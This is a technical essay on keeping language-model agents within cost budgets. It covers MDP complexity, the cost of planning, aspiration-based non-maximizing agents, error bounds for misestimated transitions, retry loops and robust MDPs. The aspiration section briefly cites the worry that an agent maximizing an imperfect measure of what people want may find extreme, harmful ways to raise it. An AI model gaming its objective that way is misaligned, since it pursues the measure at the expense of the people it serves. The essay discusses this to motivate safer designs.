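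If the state includes the world, the agent usually can't see all of it, such as the contents of a file it hasn't opened. The model is then a POMDP, for which the problem is PSPACE-complete over short horizons and undecidable for long-run averages. Taking the context alone as the state avoids this, since the agent can always see its context. The probability of each tool output is then an average over everything the agent doesn't know. But the context only grows, so the agent never returns to an earlier state, and the number of possible states rises exponentially with the number of steps.

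### A billion states from thirty facts

Linear programming takes time polynomial in the number of states, which is of little use if there are too many states to list. Suppose a coding agent tracks which of 30 tests a program passes. There are $2^{30}$ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. With five actions in each state, the linear program has more than five billion unknowns. With 300 tests, there are about $2\times10^{90}$ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

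A description of such a model can still be short. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. That sentence describes the model completely, but a table of it has 1,024 states and more than ten million transition probabilities. A compact description lists yes-or-no facts and how each action changes them. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) models sandcastle building with two facts, whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. A small decision tree for each fact is enough to define an action.

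Complexity theory measures time against the length of the input, so the same problem counts as harder when its description is shorter. Littman (1997) proved in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* that deciding whether a plan can reach a goal with sufficient probability is EXP-complete for compactly described models. If plans can take only polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Both results hold even though the agent sees its whole state.

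These theorems concern the probability of reaching a goal, but the second also applies to expected cost. If the agent incurs a cost of 1 for missing the goal and no other cost, its expected cost is the probability of missing it. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) treat expected reward directly in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*. According to Liberatore, they proved that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether a compactly described model has a strategy with a given expected reward over polynomially many steps. The problem is also in PSPACE if the strategy may depend on the history. Littman and colleagues note that, when the number of steps is unlimited, reaching a goal with a given probability is essentially equivalent to earning a given discounted reward, although a compact model may need a discount factor exponentially close to one.

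So the plain expected-cost problem is in P only if the model lists its states one by one. The formula game from the previous section, in which the agent and a fair coin set the variables, shows why. In that game the agent could not see which clause mattered, but a compact model can record every variable, so the problem is hard even when the agent sees everything. If the agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever the whole formula is false, deciding whether it can achieve an expected cost of zero is PSPACE-complete. Going from 20 variables to 30 makes the description only slightly longer but increases the number of states from about two million, which is still manageable, to about two billion.

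Writing the number of steps in binary also compresses a model, since a few digits can stand for billions of steps. Balaji and colleagues point out that their EXP-completeness result for such horizons doesn't follow directly from the usual results on compact models. A model unrolled over many steps has only polynomially many states at each step, whereas the usual proofs need exponentially many.

### What hardness does not imply

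Deciding whether a compactly described agent can keep its expected cost below a bound is PSPACE-hard, but a particular agent may still have an easy way to stay within its budget. The deep/light agent from the earlier sections can always use light mode, which costs 2 per task and keeps its average cost below 4 however many facts the model contains. To confirm this, an operator only needs to know what a light answer costs. In Liu and colleagues' definition, the agent can even answer at once without calling any tool, so it can always stay within budget. The difficult part is earning a good score within that budget.

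If the agent has to finish a task, always choosing the lowest-cost action can raise the total cost. For the agent that retries until it succeeds, using only deep attempts costs 12.5 on average, as before. If a light attempt costs 2 but succeeds only one time in ten, using only light attempts costs 20 on average, which exceeds a budget of 15. The operator can still find a good strategy by comparing these two averages.

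A hardness theorem covers a whole family of models, including those built to be difficult. Many large models are easy because they split into small ones. If an agent has to fix 30 independent faults and works on each until it succeeds, there are again a billion combinations of fixed and unfixed faults. But the expected costs add up, so the linear program needs only one state for each unfixed fault. With the original light attempts, each repair has an expected cost of 8, so all 30 have an expected cost of 240.

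The theorems are also about exact answers, whereas operators can usually accept small errors. According to Liberatore, deciding whether a given strategy's expected reward exceeds a number is PP-complete for compact models. But simulation again gives a good estimate, because a computer can efficiently draw a random next state from a compact description, as Littman and colleagues explain. If no run can cost more than 100 units, the average over 10,000 simulated runs lies within 1.4 units of the true expected cost with at least 95% probability, however many states there are. An operator who finds an average of 80 can be fairly confident that the strategy meets a bound of 90, if the model is right.

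An optimal strategy can also be too large to use. Liberatore proves that for certain compact models, no program of polynomial size can carry out an optimal strategy, unless the polynomial hierarchy (a series of complexity classes that begins with P and NP) collapses to its second level. Nor can a designer, even with unlimited time, build some other data structure of polynomial size that lets the agent quickly look up its best action in every such model. So for some models, planning everything in advance doesn't help.

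But this doesn't follow from the hardness of finding a strategy. Liberatore points out that even an undecidable problem can have a very short solution. For example, the answer to whether a given program ever stops is one bit, but no algorithm can compute that bit for every program. Similarly, "always use light mode" is a very short strategy, even for a model with a billion states.

The problem gets somewhat easier if an operator asks only for strategies that fit within a set size. Liberatore shows that deciding whether one of them reaches a given expected reward is NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete. This class contains the problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with the help of a PP computation, and it lies within PSPACE. However, the best small strategy may be worse than the best strategy overall.

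Unless P = PSPACE, no general-purpose planner can find the best strategy within a cost bound for every compact model and always finish in polynomial time. Nor can it always recognise quickly that no strategy meets the requirements. If a planner has returned nothing after an hour, the task may be impossible or just difficult.

A proof that a budget problem is in PSPACE also doesn't show that the agent will keep to its budget. The answer to the problem may be no, and finding it may take exponential time. At $10^{18}$ operations per second, $2^{100}$ operations take about 40,000 years. Even if the problem is in P, that gives no assurance about an agent that never runs an algorithm that solves it. A yes answer applies to the model, whose prices and probabilities may differ from those of the real environment.

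### When planning uses up the budget

The theory so far treats choosing an action as free. That is wrong for a language-model agent, which plans by writing tokens and has to pay for them. For example, Liu and colleagues' planner simulates the rest of a task before it allows an expensive tool call, but their budget covers only the price of tools and leaves out the cost of running the model for these simulations.

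The cost of planning can change which strategy is best. In the earlier example with routine and tricky tasks, the deep/light agent earned 0.75 on average within a bound of 4, because it could tell the two kinds apart at no cost. If it can't tell them apart, it earns 0.7. Now suppose it can tell them apart, but doing so costs 1.

An agent that checks every task has enough budget left to use deep mode on only one task in eight, and its average reward falls to 0.675, less than it would earn by never checking. If it checks 40% of tasks at random and uses deep mode for the tricky ones it finds, it earns 0.72. The checks use an average of 0.4 units per task, deep mode goes to 20% of all tasks, and average total use is again exactly 4. The agent must therefore decide how much to think as well as what to do.

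Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that designers should look for the best program for a given machine instead of the best action in each situation. A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest expected utility, but working out that action takes time. A chess program might eventually find the right move and still take $10^{50}$ times too long. Russell and Subramanian call an agent bounded-optimal if its program $l$ achieves the highest expected value $V$ of all programs that the machine $M$ can run in the environments $\mathbf{E}$:

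$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

The time and memory that each program uses already affect $V$. A behaviour can therefore be computable, meaning that some program eventually produces it, without being feasible, meaning that a program on this machine produces it in time. At least one program is always bounded-optimal, since a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. But finding one is hard, because even a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs.

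Russell and Subramanian do find the best program for simple agents. Suppose an agent can choose among several decision procedures, and procedure $i$ takes time $t_i$ and leads to an action of expected value $q_i$. If each unit of time reduces value by $c$, the agent should use the procedure with the highest $q_i-ct_i$. If the costs of deep and light mode are times, $c$ works like the penalty per unit of cost in the earlier sections. One mode is then always enough, and the two are equally good at $c=0.05$.

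If the agent doesn't know its deadline, it can run procedures with longer and longer time limits, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and keep the best answer so far. Russell and Subramanian show that, in the simplest case, this does as well as the best program for any particular deadline if the machine is four times as fast. The factor is four because the first run long enough to match that program may have a limit almost twice the time needed, and the shorter runs before it take almost as long again.

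*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) includes the cost of thinking in the MDP. Each state of this larger model, the meta-MDP, consists of the state of the world and the current state of the planning algorithm. At each step, the agent either takes the action that the planner currently recommends or does nothing while the planner executes one more instruction. Doing nothing also has a cost, and the world may change while the planner runs.

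Lin assumes that the planning algorithm is deterministic and always finishes. If the task ends at a goal and the planner eventually produces a strategy that reaches it, the meta-MDP is again a problem of minimising expected total cost. Solving it takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner on the original problem, and the general problem is P-complete. Planning costs alone therefore don't take the expected-cost problem out of P.

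Lin nevertheless considers optimal metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason, "utterly impractical". The proof constructs the meta-MDP by running the planner to the end, by which time the agent has already done the computation it was trying to limit. With 1,000 world states and a planner that takes a million steps, the meta-MDP also has up to a billion states. Solving it takes time too, so the agent would have to reason about how much metareasoning to do, and so on without end. Finally, the agent needs to know in advance how each planning step will change its strategy, and nobody knows this for a language model's next thousand tokens of reasoning.

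A practical method is to estimate whether one more round of planning is worth its cost, and to repeat the estimate after each round. Lin tested this on a windy grid of 100 by 100 cells. In one test, the agent's initial strategy had an average cost of 1,089, while an optimal one had an average cost of about 104. The method did better there than every fixed rule for how much to plan, even with the rule's best possible settings. It did less well when the wind carried the agent away from its goal during planning. Planning for one to three rounds at the start was then close to optimal, but the agent using Lin's method sometimes kept planning and got stuck.

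If an agent does the same kind of work many times, the designer can plan once and reuse the plan. If planning uses 10,000 units, that adds 0.1 units per task over 100,000 tasks. The deep/light agent would then have 3.9 units left for each task and earn 0.695 instead of 0.7. Planning again for every task makes more sense when tools and prices change, as they do in Liu and colleagues' definition.

### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

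The methods so far maximise reward within a cost bound. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, propose agents that do not maximise any measure. They worry that an agent that maximises an imperfect measure of what people want may find extreme and harmful ways to raise it. The user instead specifies a convex set of acceptable expected totals, called an aspiration set. For example, the user could ask the agent to buy ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. A cost bound combined with a minimum reward also defines an aspiration set.

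Their algorithm starts with one more reference strategy than there are quantities. It computes the expected totals of each reference strategy from every state, working backwards from the end of the task. Every weighted average of these totals is achievable, and the agent keeps one of these averages as its target at each step. It chooses its action at random so that the targets after each possible action average out to the current one. When it observes the next state, it sets a new target that is achievable from there.

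With a single quantity, the reference strategies are the ones with the lowest and highest expected totals. Suppose the deep/light agent has 100 tasks and a target of 400 for its total cost. It can achieve any expected total from 200 to 1,000. If it answers the first task in deep mode, its target for the other 99 falls to 390, which lies between their minimum of 198 and maximum of 990. The agent can keep choosing either mode until it has given 25 deep answers or 75 light ones. After that, only one mode keeps the target achievable, so the total is exactly 400 in every run.

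Random costs change this. Suppose a deep answer costs 5 or 15 with equal probability. After the first one, Dima and colleagues' rule sets the new target at 390 whether the answer cost 5 or 15, because the range of achievable totals for the remaining tasks is the same. The agent still gives 25 deep answers, and its total cost has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 25. It doesn't spend less after expensive answers, so the target doesn't enforce a hard budget. Similarly, an agent that buys 20 pieces of fruit half the time and none otherwise meets the formal requirement for ten. Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent could prefer actions that keep the variance low.

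Since many strategies usually meet the target, the agent has some freedom in how it acts. Dima and colleagues would use this freedom to make the agent safer, for example by having it stay close to the behaviour of people who do similar work, or avoid states from which a malfunction could make the environment very unpredictable. They also argue that a random choice among adequate actions is unlikely to pick an unusually harmful one. They support these ideas with arguments rather than experiments. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* explains how the approach differs from satisficing, in which an agent looks for a result that is good enough. A satisficing agent can still maximise its total, because any total above the minimum is acceptable, whereas an agent that must hit a given value can't.

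A small model needs little computation. Preparing the algorithm takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. Each decision then takes time proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. Dima and colleagues haven't proved how long it takes to find suitable reference strategies, but their experiments suggest that the number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of quantities. If the candidates' results lay in random directions around the target, the search would take an average of $2d+1$ attempts for $d$ quantities, or five for cost and reward.

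The algorithm is still impractical for compact models, because with just 30 yes-or-no facts, five actions and two possible outcomes for each action, it would have to go through about eleven billion combinations before the first step. Linear programming can also find a strategy that meets the same requirements on expected totals, so the algorithm's main advantage is the freedom it leaves in choosing actions.

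It also requires an acyclic model, in which the agent can never return to a state it has left. An agent that retries a task until it succeeds violates this requirement. Limiting the number of attempts and adding a counter to the state makes the model acyclic, but the method does not cover an agent that runs forever with a bound on its average cost. A language-model agent whose state is its growing context satisfies the requirement automatically, but its model has an enormous number of states.

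For such large models, Dima and colleagues propose estimating the reference strategies' totals by reinforcement learning, which needs only a simulator, not a table of probabilities. They report encouraging early results for a single quantity. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* tries a similar idea and finds it promising in multi-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. That work came from an internship under Jobst Heitzig, who coauthored the paper with Dima and leads SatisfIA, a research project on agents of this kind. When the estimates are learned, however, the agent's certainty of hitting its target depends on their accuracy.

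## What happens to the bound if the transition probabilities are wrong?

Operators usually have to estimate transition probabilities from logs or a simulator, and the estimates are never exact. A strategy that keeps expected cost below the bound in the model may therefore exceed it in the real environment. How far it can exceed the bound depends on the size of the errors, how long the agent runs, and how quickly it recovers from high-cost states.

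Once the strategy is fixed, each state has one row of probabilities for the next state. The total variation distance between the modelled row and the true row is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one row into the other. If the agent leaves a state with probability 0.1 in the model and 0.08 in reality, and otherwise stays there, the distance is 0.02. Let $\eta$ be the largest such distance over all states.

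A small error in a transition probability can shift the long-run average cost much more than an equally small error in the cost of a step, because it changes how much time the agent spends in each state. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that errors in the expected payoff of each step change the long-run average by no more than the largest of those errors, so misjudging each step's cost by at most 0.05 shifts the average cost by at most 0.05.

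### Over a fixed number of steps

Suppose the agent starts in a known state. After one transition, the true distribution over states is within $\eta$ of the modelled one. Each further transition adds at most $\eta$, so after $t$ transitions the distance is at most $t\eta$. If every cost lies between 0 and $C$, the expected cost of the next step is then off by at most $C\,t\,\eta$. Adding this up over $H$ steps gives

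$$C\eta\,\big(0+1+\dots+(H-1)\big)=C\,\eta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

The error bound grows with the square of $H$ because an early error can affect every later step. With costs of up to 10 per step and $\eta=0.001$, the expected cost of 100 steps can be off by at most 49.5. For 10,000 steps the formula gives about 500,000, although the total cost cannot exceed 100,000.

Results of this kind are known in reinforcement learning as simulation lemmas. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual versions become useless over long runs because they go on adding errors after the two distributions have nothing left in common. They track the overlap of the distributions instead, which is at least $(1-\eta)^t$ after $t$ transitions. This gives a sharper limit of

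$$C\left(H-\frac{1-(1-\eta)^H}{\eta}\right),$$

which is 47.9 for 100 steps and about 90,000 for 10,000 steps, and never exceeds $CH$. A two-state example reaches it exactly. In the model, the agent stays in a free state for ever. In reality, it has a probability $\eta$ at each step of moving to a state that costs $C$ per step and has no way out.

These limits apply to a strategy chosen in advance. If the operator instead picks the strategy with the lowest cost in the model, its true cost can exceed the lowest achievable cost by up to twice the limit, because the chosen strategy may cost more in reality than in the model and the best one may cost less.

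A task that runs until the agent reaches a goal has no fixed $H$. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) gives an error bound for such tasks, but it requires every step to have a positive minimum cost, and the error grows in inverse proportion to that minimum. This is because the minimum cost limits the expected length of the task. If the expected total is 8 and every step costs at least 2, the task takes at most four steps on average, but if steps can cost as little as 0.01, it may take an average of 800. For the earlier agent that makes only light attempts, the expected total rises from 8 to 40 if the true success probability is 0.05 instead of 1/4, and if that probability is zero, the agent never finishes.

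### A retry loop

Suppose an agent works indefinitely and ordinary work costs 3.9 per step. With probability 0.001 per step, the agent enters a loop in which it repeats a failing call at a cost of 10 per step, and it leaves the loop with probability 0.1 per step. If $p$ is the probability of entering and $q$ the probability of leaving, the agent spends a share $p/(p+q)$ of its steps in the loop. This share is just under 1%, so the average cost is 3.96, within the bound of 4.

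The operator may have overestimated how easily the agent gets out. The table gives the average cost for several true values of $q$. Its last column gives the largest change allowed by the error bound derived below.

| True probability of leaving | Share of steps in the loop | Average cost | Change from the model | Change the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 3.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 1.6% | 4.00 | 0.04 | 2.42 |
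| 0.01 | 9.1% | 4.45 | 0.49 | 5.44 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 6.95 | 2.99 | 5.98 |
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 6.04 | 6.04 |

The problem is easy to miss in short tests. If the agent can never leave the loop, its expected cost over the first 100 steps is 419, only slightly above the model's 395, because the agent usually hasn't entered the loop yet. Over 10,000 steps, the expected cost is about 93,900, compared with 39,600 in the model.

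Real agents have loops like this. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 language-model agent projects for cycles that can repeat without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such cycles in 47 projects. Seventeen of the cycles were retry loops, and the researchers judged that 65 of the 68 could run up unlimited bills for model calls. One planner keeps requesting a plan from the model until it gets one that the program can parse. An assistant in another project responds to an empty answer by adding a correction to the context and retrying, so each retry costs more than the last. These findings come from reading code, so they show that the loops are possible but not how often agents enter them.

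Runs with milder repetition are also longer and fail more often. *DeLoop* (2026) compares runs of the small model Qwen3-8B with and without repeated actions that yield nothing new. The looping runs took 10.5 more actions on average, added 11,000 tokens to the transcript, and failed 85% of the time instead of 68%. Some of this difference may be because harder tasks cause both loops and failures.

A cap on retries makes the average cost much less sensitive to $q$. If the program ends every loop after at most 16 steps, the average cost stays below 4 even if no retry ever succeeds, as long as the agent enters the loop no more often than the model predicts. The cap has to cover the right loop, because limiting an inner agent's turns does not stop an outer loop from repeatedly restarting it, as Hou and colleagues point out.

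### The error bound for average cost

The earlier formula is no help with a long-run average, since it only says that the average lies between 0 and $C$. A better bound uses the bias $h(s)$, the lasting difference in total cost between starting in one state and starting in another. Let $P$ be the modelled transition probabilities, $P'$ the true ones, and $g$ the modelled average cost. Rearranging the equation that defines the bias gives the expected cost of a step from state $s$ as

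$$\bar c(s)=g+\Big[h(s)-\sum_{s'}P'(s,s')\,h(s')\Big]+\sum_{s'}\big(P'(s,s')-P(s,s')\big)\,h(s').$$

Over a long run in the real environment, the terms in square brackets cancel from one step to the next, apart from the first and last. Only the final sum can shift the average. The errors in a row move at most $\eta$ of probability, and at worst they move it from the state with the lowest bias to the state with the highest. The true average $g'$ therefore satisfies

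$$|g'-g|\le\eta\,\big(\max_s h(s)-\min_s h(s)\big).$$

The difference in brackets is the span of the bias. Ortner (2024) gives this proof in *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes* and notes that the true chain can have several recurrent classes, as long as the modelled chain has only one.

In the example, a visit to the loop lasts 10 steps on average, and each step there costs 6.04 more than the average step, so the span is about 60.4. If the true probability of leaving is 0.001 instead of 0.1, then $\eta=0.099$ and the formula allows a change of up to $0.099\cdot60.4=5.98$. The actual change is 2.99, half as much, because the error matters only while the agent is in the loop, where it spends half its time. If the agent can never leave, it eventually spends all its time there, and the change equals the formula's limit.

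The span is large when the agent takes a long time to recover from an expensive state. Ortner also describes a simpler limit on the span, which is the largest difference in cost between two states multiplied by the longest average time the agent needs to get from one state to another. This limit can be far too high. The agent takes 1,000 steps on average to get from ordinary work into the loop, so the limit is 6,100, about a hundred times the true span.

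An operator can also use the formula in reverse to find how accurate the model must be. In the example, the average is 0.04 below the bound of 4, and dividing 0.04 by 60.4 gives a permitted error of 0.00066 in every row. This is almost exactly right for the probability of entering the loop, which can rise from 0.001 to 0.00167 before the average reaches 4. It is about sixty times too strict for the probability of leaving, which can fall from 0.1 to 0.06 before the average reaches 4.

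A strategy from a linear program often has a cost exactly at the bound, so an error in the transition probabilities that hides even a slightly higher true cost breaks the bound. To leave a margin, the operator can solve the program with a tighter bound. If $\eta$ is 0.0005 and the span is 60, a bound of 3.97 is enough to keep the true average at or below 4. The span can change with the strategy, so the operator has to compute it again for the new one.

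Ortner's proof also bounds the actual cost of a single run. Even if the retry-loop model is exactly right, the proof guarantees with 95% confidence only that the average cost over a million steps is at most about 4.11. The average over a finite run can exceed 4 by chance, and a large span loosens the limit on how far.

### How a tiny probability can decide the average

The bound on average cost fails if the modelled chain can settle permanently in more than one separate group of states, and no similar bound can replace it. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) gives an example with two states. The first earns nothing, and the agent leaves it with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. The second earns 1 per step, and the agent never leaves it. Starting from the first state, the long-run average is 1 for every $\varepsilon$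 above zero, but 0 if $\varepsilon$ is zero.

The same thing happens with costs. Suppose the first state has zero cost and the second costs 1 per step. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the agent waits a million steps on average before it incurs any cost, and its expected total over the first 1,000 steps is only about 0.5. But the long-run average cost is 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$, because a finite wait doesn't affect it, and drops to 0 only when $\varepsilon$ is exactly 0. Over any fixed number of steps, the expected total has no such jump and falls smoothly to zero with $\varepsilon$.

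If the model has $\varepsilon=0$, the agent stays wherever it starts, so there are two recurrent classes and the bound doesn't apply. If the model has a small positive $\varepsilon$, the bound does apply, but the span is $1/\varepsilon$. An error of size $\varepsilon$ can then change the average by $\varepsilon\cdot1/\varepsilon=1$, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

The retry loop is similar because its average cost depends only on the ratio of $p$ to $q$. If the agent enters the loop once in a million steps and leaves it equally rarely, it still spends half its time there, and its average cost is 6.95. If it can't leave, the average is 10. A model that omits the loop predicts 3.9, even though its transition probabilities for ordinary work are all correct to within one in a million.

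### Errors that leave the same transitions possible

The jump occurs because a transition that is impossible in the model is possible in reality, or vice versa. Solan (2000), in *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games*, proved that there are no jumps if the set of possible transitions stays the same. In that case, as the probabilities approach those of a given model, the best achievable average approaches that model's best average. The theorem covers two-player games, and an MDP is the special case in which only one player has any choices.

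The proof expresses how often a process visits each state as a fraction whose top and bottom are sums of products of transition probabilities, with no minus signs. A simple example is $p/(p+q)$. If every probability is correct to within a factor of $r$, a product of $n$ of them is correct to within a factor of $r^n$. Sums of such products are equally accurate because positive terms cannot cancel. In *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, Chatterjee (2011) uses this to show that the fraction is correct to within a factor of $r^{2|S|}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states.

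The retry loop has two states, so the error factor is at most $r^4$. The share of steps in the loop can grow by a factor of 1.66 before the average cost exceeds 4. The bound therefore holds if every transition probability is within 13% of its modelled value.

The guarantee requires the transition probabilities to have small relative errors, which is hard to achieve for rare transitions. An error of 0.0005 is only 0.1% of a probability of 0.5, but it is 50% of a probability of 0.001. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the model grows. With 1,000 states, probabilities accurate to within 1% give an error factor of about 440 million, which is too large to be useful.

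Chatterjee argues that assuming the possible transitions are known is often realistic, because designers usually know which variables an action can change and are unsure only about the probabilities. This is plausible for a database query that either returns rows or times out, but less so for an agent that can get stuck in ways its designer never considered. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) makes a similar assumption by letting the probabilities vary only in ways that cannot create or destroy an end component.

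Solan's theorem concerns the best achievable average, and the strategies that achieve it may change with the probabilities. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) asks as an open problem whether, in games where both players move at once, the same strategies can be nearly optimal for all sufficiently close probabilities.

### What the logs can rule out

A rare transition may never appear in the logs. If an action leads to some state with probability $p$, the chance of not seeing this in $n$ independent observations is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a transition of probability 0.001 with 95% confidence, an operator needs

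$$0.999^n\le0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln0.999}\approx2{,}995$$

observations without seeing it. They all have to be of the same action in the same state. In the retry-loop example, the agent spends about 1% of its steps in the loop, so collecting 2,995 observations there takes about 300,000 steps. If a model has 1,000 state-action pairs and each might hide one such transition, the operator needs about 9,900 observations of each pair to be 95% confident of missing none. That is nearly ten million in total.

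Even after 2,995 observations, there is a 74% chance of not having seen a transition of probability 0.0001. If that transition leads to a loop with no way out, the long-run average cost is 10, whatever else the logs contain. No finite amount of data can rule out such a transition without a further assumption.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns the best long-run average from simulated runs, to a chosen precision and confidence, without knowing the states in advance. The algorithm assumes that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. Agarwal, Guha and colleagues consider this lighter than having to know every possible transition. This assumption is harder to justify for a language-model agent, which may give a tiny probability to a very large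 number of texts, some of which could start a loop.

Agarwal and colleagues keep a separate confidence interval for each transition, compute upper and lower limits for the average from these intervals, and collect more data where it helps most. They avoid general error bounds based on the worst-estimated transition, describing such bounds as practically unusable for models with more than a handful of states.

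The number of observations needed also depends on the statistical method. To guarantee an average below 4, the operator in the example has to show that the agent enters the loop with probability at most 0.00167. If the true probability is 0.001, this takes more than three million observations with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool that ignores how rare the event is. With a method suited to rare events, observing 11 entries into the loop in 11,000 steps of ordinary work is enough for 95% confidence.

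All these figures depend on the logs coming from the same conditions as the agent's future work. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found loops of repeated actions in 22% of GPT-5.5's runs on tasks of one to three steps, but in 70% of runs on tasks of eleven or more. An operator who uses short tasks to estimate the probability of entering a loop may therefore greatly underestimate it for long tasks.

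Cutting test runs short can also distort the estimated probability of leaving a loop. Suppose the true probability is 0.001 per step and the operator follows each loop for up to 50 steps. The few loops that end in that time last about 25 steps on average, so an operator who counts only those will estimate the probability at 0.04, forty times the true value. The correct estimate is the number of exits divided by the total steps spent in all loops, including those still running when the test stopped.

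## Can one strategy keep the bound across a whole set of models?

An operator who does not know a transition probability exactly can often give a range for it. A robust MDP makes such ranges part of the model. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it has a set $\mathcal U(s,a)$ of possible probability distributions over the next state instead of a single one. A strategy $\sigma$ keeps average cost below $b$ robustly if it does so in every model $P$ that these sets allow:

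$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb E^{\sigma}_{P}[\mathrm{AC}]\le b.$$

Most of the theory assumes rectangularity, which means that each state-action pair varies independently of the others. The assumption gets its name because when two quantities vary independently within intervals, their possible values form a rectangle.

In the retry loop from the previous section, ordinary work costs 3.9 per step, the agent enters the loop with probability 0.001, and each step there costs 10. Suppose the operator knows only that the probability of leaving lies between 0.05 and 0.2. The worst value is 0.05. The agent then spends 1/51 of its steps in the loop, and its average cost is 4.02, just above the bound of 4. If ordinary work costs $w$ per step, the bound holds across the whole range when

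$$\tfrac{50}{51}\,w+\tfrac{1}{51}\cdot10\le4,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w\le3.88.$$

If the range reaches 0, no reduction in $w$ is enough to keep the bound. An agent that keeps risking the loop eventually enters it, and in the worst model it stays there at a cost of 10 per step. The agent needs a way of working that avoids the loop, or a cap on retries.

### A game against nature

Suppose the agent can also work carefully, testing each call before making it. Careful work costs 3.98 per step and never leads into the loop. If the probability of leaving is 0.1, ordinary work costs slightly less, averaging 3.96 per step. But only careful work keeps the bound for every probability from 0.05 to 0.2.

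To find such strategies in general, theorists treat the problem as a game. At each step the agent picks an action, and an imaginary opponent called nature then picks the distribution in $\mathcal U(s,a)$ that is worst for the agent. If the worst-case average $g$ is the same from every state, it satisfies an equation like the one for the bias in an ordinary MDP:

$$g+h(s)=\min_{a}\Big\{c(a)+\max_{P\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,h(s')\Big\}.$$

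In the example, set $h(\text{work})=0$. Careful work gives $g=3.98$. In the loop, the worst case is the lowest probability of leaving, so $3.98+h(\text{loop})=10+0.95\,h(\text{loop})$ and $h(\text{loop})=120.4$. The right-hand side for ordinary work is then $3.9+0.001\cdot120.4\approx4.02$, which is more than 3.98, so careful work is the better choice.

The agent gains nothing by choosing between the two at random. Nature sees which action the agent has taken before it responds, so the worst case of a mixture is the weighted average of the two worst cases. Memory doesn't help either, because both sides have the same options every time the agent returns to a state. Wang and Atia, extending earlier work, state that for every closed rectangular set, one pure memoryless strategy achieves the best worst-case average from every starting state at once, even if nature remembers the whole history.

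The worst-case cost of a memoryless strategy is also no higher when the probabilities can change over time within their ranges. The guarantee therefore covers a service whose faults last longer at night or after an update, as long as the probability of leaving the faulty state stays within its range.

It covers finite runs too. With ordinary work at 3.88, the equation gives $g=4$ and $h(\text{loop})=120$, and at every step the cost plus the expected bias of the next state is at most 4 plus the current bias. Adding this up over $T$ steps gives

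$$\mathbb E[\text{cost of }T\text{ steps}]\le4T+h(\text{start})-\mathbb E[h(\text{end})].$$

An agent that starts with ordinary work therefore has an expected total cost of at most $4T$ for every $T$. If it starts in the loop, the bound is $4T + 120$.

Sometimes the worst case is a limit that no single model reaches. Suppose an agent waits at no cost, and at each step it has probability $x$ of entering a contract that costs 10 per step forever and probability $x^2$ of entering a free one. The operator knows only that $x$ lies between 0 and 0.1. For any positive $x$, the agent eventually enters the costly contract with probability $x/(x+x^2)=1/(1+x)$, so its expected average cost approaches 10 as $x$ shrinks. At $x=0$ it waits forever and pays nothing. The operator has to compare the bound with 10, although no value of $x$ gives an expected average cost of exactly 10. This cannot happen when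 each set of possible transition probabilities is a polytope.

### How hard the game is

When the sets are polytopes, nature only needs to choose among the corners, because the expected bias of the next state is a weighted sum of the probabilities. For the retry loop, the corners are 0.05 and 0.2. The robust MDP then becomes a finite game in which two players take turns and chance decides what follows. Latha and colleagues show how to translate efficiently between such games and robust MDPs in both directions.

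The agent's strategy is a short proof of a yes answer to the threshold problem. Once that strategy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP, and linear programming can compute the highest cost nature can cause. Nature's best memoryless strategy is likewise a short proof of a no answer, because one can check that no agent strategy keeps the bound against it. The problem is therefore in both NP and coNP, the class of problems whose no answers have short proofs. This made it unlikely to be NP-hard, but for a long time nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm.

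Latha and colleagues prove that the problem is as hard as solving simple stochastic games. In these games two players and chance move a token around a graph, and one player tries to bring it to a target. Gurvich and Miltersen had shown in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (2008) that simple stochastic games and games about long-run averages translate into each other in polynomial time. This holds even if the averages involve only small numbers, so the difficulty did not come from numbers with many digits.

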